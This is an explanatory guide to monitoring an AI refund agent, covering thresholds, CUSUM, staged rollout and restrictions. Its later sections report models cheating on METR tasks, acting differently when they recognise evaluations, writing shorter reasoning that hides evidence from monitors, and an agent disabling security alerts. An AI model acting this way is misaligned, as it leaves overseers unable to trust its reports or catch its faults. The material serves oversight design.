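At the 0.4% limit on wrongful refunds, the agent is losing as much money as the board will accept, so the retailer needs an alert threshold well below that. Suppose engineers have fixed the faults that the audits uncovered, and the rate has settled at 0.2%. The retailer must then decide how many errors in a month's audit should trigger an investigation, and what the agent may do during the investigation.

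### Forms of threshold

The Institute of Operational Risk describes three basic forms of threshold (cap, floor and collar) and some specialised ones, including trend and repeated-use thresholds.

| Form | Alerts when the indicator | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Rises to a set value | Seven refunds in a week rely on an unconfirmed promise |
| Floor | Falls below a set value | Reviewers refuse fewer than 16 of 20 planted refunds |
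| Collar | Leaves a set range | The agent refers less than 2% or more than 8% of cases to staff |
| Trend | Moves the same way for several periods | Audited errors rise three months in a row |
| Repeated breach | Comes close to another threshold too often | Unconfirmed-promise refunds reach six in more than four weeks of a year |

A collar suits referrals because an agent that refers too few cases may be deciding ones it should leave to people, and an agent that refers too many may have lost access to a tool. The retailer should also set a floor for the number of traces, because a floor can reveal a broken monitor. If traces arrive for only 30,000 of the month's 50,000 cases, every count of bad events will fall and the agent will appear to be within every cap.

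The Institute illustrates escalation with a company that usually has between 50 and 100 open customer complaints a month. At 100, the managers of the responsible unit must act. At 120, division managers are also informed, and at 150, general management is too. The gaps between thresholds should be wide enough for unit managers to act before their superiors get involved, but narrow enough that a serious problem reaches those superiors quickly.

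A gap measured in complaints works because complaints accumulate slowly. But an agent that pays $500 in every case goes from its first wrongful refund to its twentieth in about 17 minutes, so the retailer also needs deadlines for responding to alerts. For example, if the head of refunds hasn't responded within an hour, the alert could go to the operations director.

The Institute's example of a trend threshold is complaints rising from 50 to 60, 70 and 80, when managers could act instead of waiting for 100. However, four unrelated values will be in rising order by chance one time in 24, so an indicator checked every month would raise a false trend alert about once every two years. The retailer's 48 indicators would together raise about two false alerts a month.

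The repeated-breach threshold is meant to detect managers who let a problem grow until it almost reaches another threshold and then push it back down. The Institute suggests an alert when more than four reports in a year come within 10% of that threshold. It also advises companies to start with simple thresholds and add specialised ones later.

The Institute recommends setting the first threshold by looking at past values and finding the level at which managers begin to feel slight discomfort. This is a reasonable start, but an audit examines only a sample of cases, and the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. The retailer should therefore also calculate how often a threshold would trigger an alert when the underlying error rate has not changed.

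### How often the alert is wrong

Suppose the retailer raises its random audit from 400 to 1,000 cases a month. At an error rate of 0.2%, the auditors will find two errors in an average month. If errors are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly *k* errors when the average is *λ*:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

For *λ* = 2, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0% and 9.0%. They add up to 94.7%, so an alert at five errors will fire in about 5% of months even though the agent hasn't changed.

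If the error rate doubles to 0.4%, *λ* becomes 4. The probability of four errors or fewer is then 63%, so the alert catches the doubling in only 37% of months. More audits improve this:

| Audits per month | Normal number of errors | Alert at | False alarms | Months in which it catches a doubling | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 3 | 5% | 22% | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 5% | 37% | 167 hours |
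| 2,000 | 4 | 8 | 5% | 55% | 333 hours |
| 5,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% | 833 hours |

A larger audit can cost more than the errors it is meant to detect. If wrongful refunds double, the extra 100 a month cost $10,000. At $25 an hour, increasing the number of audits from 1,000 to 5,000 costs almost $17,000 every month, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A larger sample is easier to justify if each of an agent's errors costs more than $100.

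Even small audit samples detect large changes. If the error rate rises tenfold to 2%, 400 monthly audits will contain eight errors on average, and an alert set at three errors will fire in 99% of months.

The calculated false-alarm rates are too low if errors share a cause. If errors in the 1,000 audits always came in pairs, five or more would occur in 8% of normal months instead of 5%. The retailer can check for this by comparing the spread of its past monthly counts with the Poisson probabilities.

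Firms can reduce false alarms with what the Institute calls a "repetitive touch" trigger, which fires only if the indicator is still in breach in the next period. With 1,000 audits and an alert at five, this lowers the chance of a false alarm in any two consecutive months from about 10% to 0.3%. But it also lowers the chance that a doubling sets off the alert in its first two months, from 60% to 14%. A repetitive trigger is a poor choice where serious damage can occur within one period.

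### Detecting small, lasting changes with CUSUM

Four errors in a month are unremarkable, since four or more occur in one normal month in seven. But several such months in succession suggest that the error rate has risen. An alert that considers each month separately ignores this pattern, whereas a cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the small excesses. The retailer would calculate it as follows:

1. Choose the normal number of errors and the number worth detecting. With 1,000 audits a month, these are 2 and 4.
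2. Calculate a reference value between them. For Poisson counts, the usual formula is (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2.9, which the retailer can round to 3.
3. Start the sum at zero. Each month, add the number of errors and subtract 3. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alert when the sum reaches a chosen value, here 4.

In this example, the error rate doubles at the start of month 4:

| Month | Errors | Previous sum + errors − 3 | New sum |
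|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 | 4: alert |

No month reached five errors, so the simple alert never fired. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in month 3, so engineers should first look at what changed shortly after that. Once they have fixed the cause, they reset the sum to zero.

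How well a rule performs depends on how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to notice a real change:

| Rule, with 1,000 audits a month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Five errors in one month | 19 months | 2.7 months |
| Six errors in one month | 60 months | 4.7 months |
| CUSUM reaches 3 | 37 months | 3.3 months |
| CUSUM reaches 4 | 85 months | 4.2 months |

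A CUSUM with an alert at 4 raises fewer false alarms and detects a doubling sooner than a monthly alert at six errors. Compared with a monthly alert at five errors, a CUSUM with an alert at 3 halves the number of false alarms but takes about 18 days longer to detect a doubling. The improvement is useful but modest, because both methods rely on the same few errors.

Four months is a long time for a doubling to go unnoticed, but the retailer can shorten the delay by auditing more cases each week. If the auditors read 1,000 cases a week, the CUSUM would take about four weeks to detect the doubling. The retailer can update the sum every day for an indicator that software calculates for every case, such as refunds that rely on an unconfirmed promise.

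### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A false-alarm rate of 5% is only a convention. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a false alarm leads to 80 hours of needless investigation at $25 an hour, or $2,000. A missed doubling costs $10,000 in extra wrongful refunds before the next audit. If the retailer expects the error rate to have doubled in one month out of ten, the average monthly cost of mistakes is

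0.9 × P(false alarm) × $2,000 + 0.1 × P(miss) × $10,000

Investigation isn't the only possible response. The retailer could also require a person to approve every refund for a month. At 30 seconds each, this would take 417 hours and cost about $10,000 if the alarm was false. The table compares the two responses:

| Respond at | False alarm | Missed doubling | Average cost if the response is to investigate | Average cost if the response is to approve every refund |
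|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 32% | 24% | $820 | $3,150 |
| 4 errors | 14% | 43% | **$690** | $1,720 |
| 5 errors | 5% | 63% | $720 | $1,100 |
| 6 errors | 2% | 79% | $810 | **$930** |
| 7 errors | 0.5% | 89% | $900 | **$930** |
| 8 errors | 0.1% | 95% | $950 | $960 |

The retailer should therefore investigate at four errors and restrict the agent at six or seven. If a missed doubling cost $50,000 instead, investigating at two errors would be worthwhile, even though more than half of normal months would set off the alert.

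The same reasoning gives a general rule. The retailer should respond when the probability that something is wrong exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For an investigation, this is 2,000/12,000, or 17%. The probability that the rate has doubled is 11% after three errors and 19% after four.

The costs are estimates, and the one-in-ten chance of a doubling is little more than a guess. But the average cost is nearly the same whether an investigation starts at four errors or five, so a moderate mistake in these figures does little harm. The calculation also assumes that people respond to every alert. They become less likely to do so as false alarms accumulate, which is a reason to choose the higher of two thresholds with similar costs.

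### A single event as the trigger

The board wants no more than one needless opening of a customer's record a year. A threshold based on a rate can't enforce this. If the retailer counted events over a year and wanted a false-alarm rate below 5%, it would have to set the alert at four events. That alert would catch a doubling to two events a year in only 14% of years, and the agent could needlessly open three customers' records before anybody had to act.

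For rare and severe harm, one confirmed event should be enough to trigger a response. The trigger is meant to stop a fault from affecting a second customer while engineers look for the cause. One event doesn't prove that the agent has become worse, because even an agent that averages one event a year will have at least one in 63% of years.

Until a person confirms a breach, the response should be quick but narrow. If the agent opens a record that doesn't match the customer and the case isn't a gift return, the software can pause that case and pass it to a person, so a false alarm delays only one refund. If the person confirms that the lookup was needless, the agent loses the ability to search for customers across all cases.

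### Baselines for an agent that changes every month

The Institute recommends collecting at least six months of data, and preferably a year, before setting thresholds. For the retailer's audits, this is sound advice. Suppose the auditors find exactly two errors in every 1,000 cases. The 95% interval for the true error rate narrows as follows:

| Months of audits | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
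|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.10% to 0.35% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.13% to 0.30% |

After one month, the retailer can't tell whether the agent is well within the 0.4% limit or far beyond it. A wrong baseline also makes the alert unreliable. If the true rate was 0.3% from the start, an alert set at five errors would go off in 18% of months even if the agent hadn't changed.

But the retailer changes its agent about once a month, so a year of data would cover about twelve versions. Several methods can deal with this, and all have weaknesses.

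#### Provisional thresholds from tests

The retailer can estimate a new version's error rate before release. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, written for simpler applications than agents, gives guidance on what test scores are good enough and how much testing a given context requires.

Comparing two versions on the same cases is especially efficient. The retailer could run 5,000 past cases through the old and new versions on a copy of its systems, and have auditors read only those where the decisions differ. Suppose there are 60. In 20, only the new version is wrong, in four only the old one is, and in the rest both decisions are acceptable. If the versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would be about 0.2%. The new version makes 16 more errors in 5,000 cases, which would raise the error rate from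 0.2% to about 0.5%, so the retailer shouldn't release it.

The auditors need ten hours for this, compared with more than 800 for all 5,000 cases. But they never see errors that both versions make, and past cases can't show how customers would react to the new version's messages. A threshold based on such a test should therefore be provisional.

#### Staged rollout

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or lower-risk systems. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did this with AI coding assistants. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, only on non-critical systems, and without connecting to outside tools through MCP. During this phase, it began setting up central logging and monitoring. The second phase gradually extends the assistants to other agencies.

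The retailer could limit the damage from a fault by giving a new version only 5% of its cases, or about 83 a day. If the new version paid $500 in every case for four hours, the retailer would lose about $6,900, which is within the $10,000 that the board accepts for a single fault. If the new version handled all the cases, the loss would be about $138,000. The old version handles the other 95% at the same time, so a sale or a holiday affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

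After nine days, the new version will have handled 750 cases. If auditors read them all and the retailer withdraws any version with four or more errors, the retailer would wrongly withdraw a version with a 0.2% error rate about 7% of the time and catch a version with a 1% error rate 94% of the time. It would usually miss a doubling of the error rate to 0.4%, so the regular audits have to continue after the rollout. Reading 750 cases takes 125 hours, which is another reason to combine small edits into one monthly release.

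#### Resetting after each change

The retailer can also start a new baseline whenever the model, prompt or tools change, so that it doesn't compare the agent with a version no longer in use. But if every version is slightly worse than the last, each will look normal against its own baseline. The limit should therefore depend on the board's tolerance and not change with the baseline.

Changes outside the agent can also make a baseline obsolete. IMDA advises companies to define what triggers a review, including technical changes, business changes, new legal requirements and unusual behaviour by the agent. For the retailer, a new returns policy should trigger a review even if nobody has edited the prompt.

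#### Rolling baselines

A rolling baseline describes an agent's recent behaviour. AWS recommends updating it weekly for agents that developers are still changing often, and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS reasons that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so every day would eventually look unusual against a baseline from the day of release. It also argues that automatically adjusting baselines catch gradual drift that fixed thresholds miss.

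This is true of a change that is fast compared with the baseline. For example, if referrals to staff jump from 3% to 5% in a week, they stay within the retailer's collar of 2% to 8%, but a rolling baseline would flag them. Slow deterioration is different, because the baseline moves with it. Suppose the rate of wrongful refunds rises by a tenth every month, and the retailer raises an alert when it is 50% above the previous month's:

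| Month | Error rate | Increase on previous month | Rolling alert at +50% | Fixed alert at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | – | No | No |
| 5 | 0.32% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.43% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 12 | 0.63% | 10% | No | Yes |

The agent passes its limit in month 8 and its error rate has tripled after a year, but the rolling alert never fires. A rolling baseline loosens the threshold as the agent gets worse, whereas the Institute expects companies to tighten their thresholds as they get better at managing a risk.

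The retailer can use both a rolling baseline and fixed thresholds. The baseline is good at detecting sudden changes in behaviour, such as an unusual mix of tool calls, when nobody knows in advance what a bad value is. Any metric that measures harm should have a fixed threshold derived from the limit. For new versions, staged rollout is the most useful of these methods because it measures real cases and limits the loss while there is still little evidence.

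### Singapore's guidance on alerts and failsafes

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated in June, describes three ways to generate alerts. A company can set fixed rules, such as an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too often within a certain time. It can also use statistical methods to find unusual behaviour, or have other agents watch for anomalies.

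IMDA also advises companies to decide on an intervention for each type of alert:

- A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review.
- A higher-priority alert might require halting the agent until a person has assessed the situation.
- A catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent calls for measures such as shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

An agent's action should be denied by default if the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable, or if the action is a new kind for which nobody has set an approval policy. IMDA also wants companies to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and to make sure that nobody can delete the record of what it did.

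The passages on monitoring give no values, so a company still has to decide how many repeated calls are too many and how long a halt may last. IMDA's case studies are more specific about design. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to pay salaries. Before each monthly run, the company's human resources director authorises a maximum for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. This limit adjusts to the size of the workforce but not to the agent's mistakes. The case study doesn't report how often the agent has reached the maximum.

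In October, IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists its four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The kit also covers whether safeguards work as expected, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. For the retailer, that would include deliberately setting off each trigger to check that the agent loses what it should. The guidance may soon change again, because a week before the launch a minister said the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

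### What the agent loses

Stopping the agent is the most drastic response, and often a smaller restriction is enough:

| What the agent loses | Example | Suitable for | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | It takes 20 cases an hour and the rest wait | An unexplained change in several indicators | Slower replies |
| Spending | Its cap falls from $500 to $100 | Wrongful refunds | Staff approve more refunds |
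| Permissions | It can no longer search for customers | Needless opening of records | Staff handle cases with mistyped order numbers |
| Operation | It stops | A fault whose extent nobody knows | Staff handle every case, or customers wait |

The restriction should match the harm. Lowering the spending cap wouldn't protect customers' records, and removing the customer search wouldn't prevent inflated refunds.

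The type of alert also affects who needs to know. AWS suggests sending performance problems to an automated investigation, unusual behaviour to a human reviewer, and anything relevant to security straight to the people who handle emergencies. It warns that teams start to ignore real problems if every anomaly is treated as equally urgent. At the retailer, a slow reply from the courier's system would trigger an automated investigation. An alert about skipped policy checks would go to the head of refunds, and one about the opening of a stranger's record would go to the privacy officer.

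The Institute of Operational Risk recommends responding to a breach with an action plan that has an owner, a named individual to carry it out and a completion date. The agent's restrictions should stay in place until that individual has finished. For the first half hour after a severe alert, the retailer could follow OpenAI's rule and pause the activity unless staff can confirm that the alert is false.

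Restoring the agent should be harder than restricting it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop it without permission, because a delay can be expensive and a needless stop usually isn't. To restart it, the retailer could require approval from both the head of refunds, who knows the work, and a risk manager who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog. The agent could then handle 5% of cases at first, as a new version would.

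The same two people should approve any change to a threshold, so that a team under pressure cannot end a breach by raising the threshold. The Institute considers such changes common, especially for new indicators, but wants a clear procedure for who may propose and approve them.

### When to stop without asking

An automatic stop makes sense when waiting for a person would probably cost more than stopping needlessly. The agent saves the retailer $200,000 a month in wages, or about $280 an hour, so a needless stop costs roughly that much per hour if staff take over the work. An agent that pays $500 in every case loses up to $34,700 an hour, so stopping it is worthwhile even if the alarm has only a 1% chance of being real.

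An agent that misjudges every partly delivered order costs the retailer only $139 an hour. Stopping the agent completely would cost twice that. But partly delivered orders are 2% of its cases, so the retailer could stop giving it those orders for about $6 an hour. A person can decide the next morning whether to make that change.

The cost of $280 an hour applies only if people are available to do the work. At ten minutes a case, replacing the agent would take about 12 people working at once, and the retailer may no longer employ them. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over, and may not know how to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent fails. Without replacements, a four-hour stop leaves about 280 customers waiting. A delayed refund is a nuisance, but a hospital that stops its triage agent without a fallback could harm patients.

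Stopping the agent in the middle of a case can also do damage. If it has paid a refund but not recorded it, it may pay the refund again after the restart. The retailer should let the agent finish any case in which it has already paid, unless the payments themselves are the fault, and have the payment system reject a second refund for the same item.

Automatic stops can also let outsiders shut down the agent. If it stops after 20 suspicious messages, a prankster can stop it by sending that many. Text that customers write should therefore at most pause their own cases, and shutting down the whole agent should depend on something customers can't easily control, such as the total amount paid.

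The hourly cap on refunds is a good candidate for automation. When refunds in any 60 minutes reach $10,000, the payment system holds all further payments until the manager on duty has looked at the latest refunds. A sudden fault can then cost at most $10,000 before the hold. Ordinary refunds average $6,900 an hour, and if single refunds have a standard deviation of $100, the total will reach the cap by chance several times a month, more often in busy hours. These false alarms are tolerable because each one delays customers only briefly, but they would be far too frequent if each one stopped the whole agent.

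### The completed table

The retailer can now set thresholds for its six indicators and the hourly cap. The limit for audited errors has two parts. Seven errors in one month indicate a large increase, and a CUSUM of 4 indicates a smaller, sustained one.

Two indicators now average three cases a week each: refunds that rely on an unconfirmed promise, and refunds of $450–500 for items that cost more. Each indicator will reach seven or more by chance in about 3% of weeks. The limit of 20 comes from the board's maximum of $10,000 for a single fault, which is the total of 20 refunds at $500 each.

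Reviewers who catch 90% of bad requests would catch fewer than 16 of the 20 planted refunds in 4% of months, while reviewers who catch 60% would do so in 95% of months. Together, the alert thresholds for these three indicators and the audit would produce about one false alarm every two months.

| Indicator | Alert threshold | Who responds, and by when | Limit | What happens at the limit | Who may restore |
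|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors in 1,000 random audits a month | 4 errors | Head of refunds, two working days | 7 errors, or a CUSUM of 4 | A person approves every refund | Head of refunds and risk manager |
| Lookups that don't match the customer | 1 unexplained lookup; the case pauses automatically | Privacy officer, one hour | 1 confirmed needless lookup | The agent loses its customer search at once | Privacy officer and risk manager, after tests with mistyped order numbers |
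| Refunds that rely on an unconfirmed promise | 7 in a week | Head of refunds, one working day | 20 in a week | The agent can't pay refunds that cite a promise | Head of refunds and risk manager |
| Refunds of $450–500 for items over $500 | 7 in a week | Head of refunds, one working day | 20 in a week | A person approves every refund above $450 | Head of refunds and risk manager |
| Planted refunds that reviewers refuse, out of 20 a month | Fewer than 16 | Reviewers' manager, one week | Fewer than 12 | A second person checks every refund above $500 | Risk manager, after a new set of 20 |
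| Changes since the last evaluation | 1 untested prompt edit | Lead engineer, same day | 1 untested change of model or tool | The new version gets at most 5% of cases | Lead engineer and risk manager, after 750 audited cases with fewer than 4 errors |
| Total refunds in any 60 minutes | None, because the hold is automatic | Manager on duty, 15 minutes | $10,000 | The payment system holds all further refunds | Manager on duty, after checking the latest refunds |

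## When an indicator stops tracking the risk

The retailer chose its six indicators because each had some connection to wrongful refunds or to needless access to customers' records. That connection can weaken later, and using the indicator may weaken it. The Institute of Operational Risk warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The Institute says an indicator that becomes a target may lose its relevance because managers start to manage the number instead of the risk.

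Indicators can also fail when nobody is trying to improve their values. The work may change until an indicator's definition no longer fits it, or the agent may behave differently when somebody measures it. The retailer needs to know which has happened because the remedies differ.

### People manage the number

Suppose the head of refunds is tired of alerts about refunds based on a customer's unconfirmed claim that staff promised one. An engineer changes the prompt so that the agent writes a note in the customer's file whenever it accepts such a claim. The indicator counts refunds without a staff note, but its software treats the agent's notes as staff notes. The count falls from three a week to zero, although the agent pays the same refunds. A risk manager must approve threshold changes, but that rule doesn't help because the threshold is still seven. Counting only notes written from employees'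 logins as staff notes would fix the problem.

An indicator can also improve when the agent hasn't, even if nobody is gaming it. Suppose engineers write 20 versions of the prompt and keep the one that passes the most of 50 test cases. If every version handles 90% of such cases correctly, the best will typically pass 48 or 49 by chance, and the retailer will think its agent is right about 97% of the time. The retailer should test the chosen version again on cases the engineers haven't used.

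### The definition no longer fits the work

At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent makes 100 wrongful refunds a month. Suppose the retailer then lets it offer store vouchers instead of card refunds, and 30% of customers take one. If the auditors still count only wrongful card refunds, the recorded rate falls to 0.14%, and 30 wrongful vouchers a month go uncounted.

Even with unchanged work, a definition can decide the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

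| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and it believes the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

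The retailer's audit has a similar weakness. Suppose 1,000 cases contain two clear errors and five goodwill refunds that the policy doesn't allow but a manager might have approved. Two errors are normal, but with seven, a person has to approve every refund. The retailer should decide how to count goodwill refunds before the audit. If it changes the definition later, it should calculate the indicator both ways for a few months so nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for an improvement.

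### The agent responds to measurement

The retailer tests its agent on a copy of its systems. If all the invented customers there have the surname Test and placed their orders on the same afternoon, the model may recognise the test and check each customer's identity more carefully than usual. The test would then find no needless lookups, even though they continue in live use.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it seems to be becoming more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the several models that had originally done the work. In tests by Apollo Research, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Partly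 for this reason, Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests substantial evidence about the model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of awareness in Astra's successor than in Astra.

These figures include only what a model writes down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares written awareness in tests and in real use, and cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

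Recognising a test matters to the retailer only if the agent then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence telling the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the sentence, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the shortcut fell from 57% to 53%, while for Fable 5.2 it fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and used an unusually obvious cue, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

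Models can also do worse in a test than in real use. In November, two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

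The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they could match test and real cases only approximately. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The retailer therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that they are always too good.

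Other research suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, and a later one in which models' written awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that how well a model detects a test and how much it changes its behaviour in one can diverge substantially. Neither the 2025 study nor the tests of open models covered Astra or Fable 5.2, so they don't establish whether the effect is small in the newest models.

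The retailer can make its tests more realistic by using past cases, although OpenAI warns that models may still notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools. It can also compare the agent's behavior in tests and in real work, using a measure such as the share of cases the agent refers to staff. If the agent refers 9% of cases in tests but 4% in real work, the tests are a poor guide. The random audit avoids most of the problem, because the auditors choose real cases after the agent has finished them.

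### Reasoning text and tool-call records

Some indicators depend on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. For example, the retailer could count how often the agent writes that it is unsure of the returns policy. Suppose this count falls from 300 a month to 120 after a model update. The agent may be unsure less often, or it may write less.

The second explanation is realistic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests that gave the model no reason to hide anything, the decline came mostly from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length, but it persisted in a few tests.

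Astra may not be an isolated case. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

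Evidence is mixed on whether monitors work better when they can read an agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests without evasion, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But in an AISI simulation, a monitoring model missed 19% of Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account of this result gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified to the monitor.

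*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sensibly proposes that preserving reasoning text is worth the effort only if monitoring it alongside actions works materially better than monitoring actions alone. The retailer can check this by running its monitoring model on the same audited cases with and without the reasoning, and comparing how many harmful cases it finds.

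An indicator based on reasoning text works better for choosing cases to review than for setting a limit. A limit should be based on records of tool calls and payments, kept in systems the agent can't edit. These records show which customer's file the agent opened and how much it paid, even if the agent writes no reasoning.

Tool-call records have weaknesses too. OpenAI points out that actions alone may not distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. The distinction matters less for refunds, since the retailer loses the same $100 either way. But the count of refunds that rely on an unconfirmed promise may depend on the agent's explanation of why it paid. The retailer could instead count refunds where the customer claims a promise, no employee has confirmed it and the policy gives no other ground for payment.

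None of this shows that ordinary business agents hide what they do. OpenAI's findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and much of the other evidence concerns coding or hacking. In the replay of staff coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 cases, or 0.063%. The monitor relied on the model's reasoning, so it may have missed some misbehaviour. There seem to be no public measurements of how a customer-service agent's behaviour changes under audit, or of how often its reasoning omits important information.

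### A yearly check of each indicator

An indicator that was useful when the retailer adopted it needs regular validation. The Institute's revised guidance has a section on validating indicators after the fact. For the retailer, a yearly routine could have five steps:

1. *Record whether a warning came in time.* For each loss event, note which indicators had crossed their thresholds, when they did so and how much of the loss was still avoidable. Include faults that staff fixed early. Otherwise an indicator gets no credit for the losses it prevented.
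2. *Count false alarms.* An alert is false if the investigation found no fault. The absence of a loss isn't enough, because the alert may be the reason nothing happened.
3. *Plant harmless test cases.* An engineer enters the harmful pattern into the records directly, with an invented customer and a blocked payment, and notes whether the indicator picks it up. This tests the check itself, so it doesn't matter whether the agent recognises a test.
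4. *Have somebody independent check the data.* A person who doesn't answer to the agent's owner recalculates a few weeks of the indicator from the original logs.
5. *Apply a written rule.* The rule states when the retailer keeps, replaces or retires an indicator, and who decides.

Planted cases are essential for testing whether rare harm is detected. The retailer may see only one needless lookup a year, but it can plant 20 in an afternoon. Even if it finds all 20, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least about 86%.

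An independent check can also show that an indicator has fallen even though the risk has not. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. A manager who saw only the number of alerts would have thought security had improved.

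The Institute recommends that internal audit validate the selection of indicators and the handling of their data early in the programme. After that, the people who use an indicator should periodically check that its data are still accurate. The Institute also wants a documented procedure for removing an indicator that covers who may approve the removal, what happens to the old data and whether to recalculate past values for a replacement.

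### Keep, replace or retire?

For example, the count of refunds of $450–500 for items that cost more than $500 is meant to catch refunds reduced to avoid human approval. The retailer considers a warning timely if it comes before the fault has cost $5,000, half the loss the board accepts from a single fault.

Its written rule keeps an indicator that meets three conditions over the year:

- It gave a timely warning of at least half of the faults it should catch.
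- At least a third of its alerts led to a fault.
- It flagged at least 80% of planted cases.

If the indicator fails, the retailer replaces its definition when a change in the work explains the failure, and retires the indicator when nothing does. These cut-offs are judgements, but setting them beforehand prevents the agent's owner from choosing them to suit the result.

After a year, the record looks like this:

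| | January–June | July–December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found by any method | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Faults with a timely warning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alerts | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted cases flagged | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Half of the alerts pointed to a fault, which is enough. But the indicator fails overall because it gave a timely warning of only 43% of the faults and flagged only 50% of the planted cases. Judged on the yearly totals alone, it looks like a mediocre indicator that the retailer should retire.

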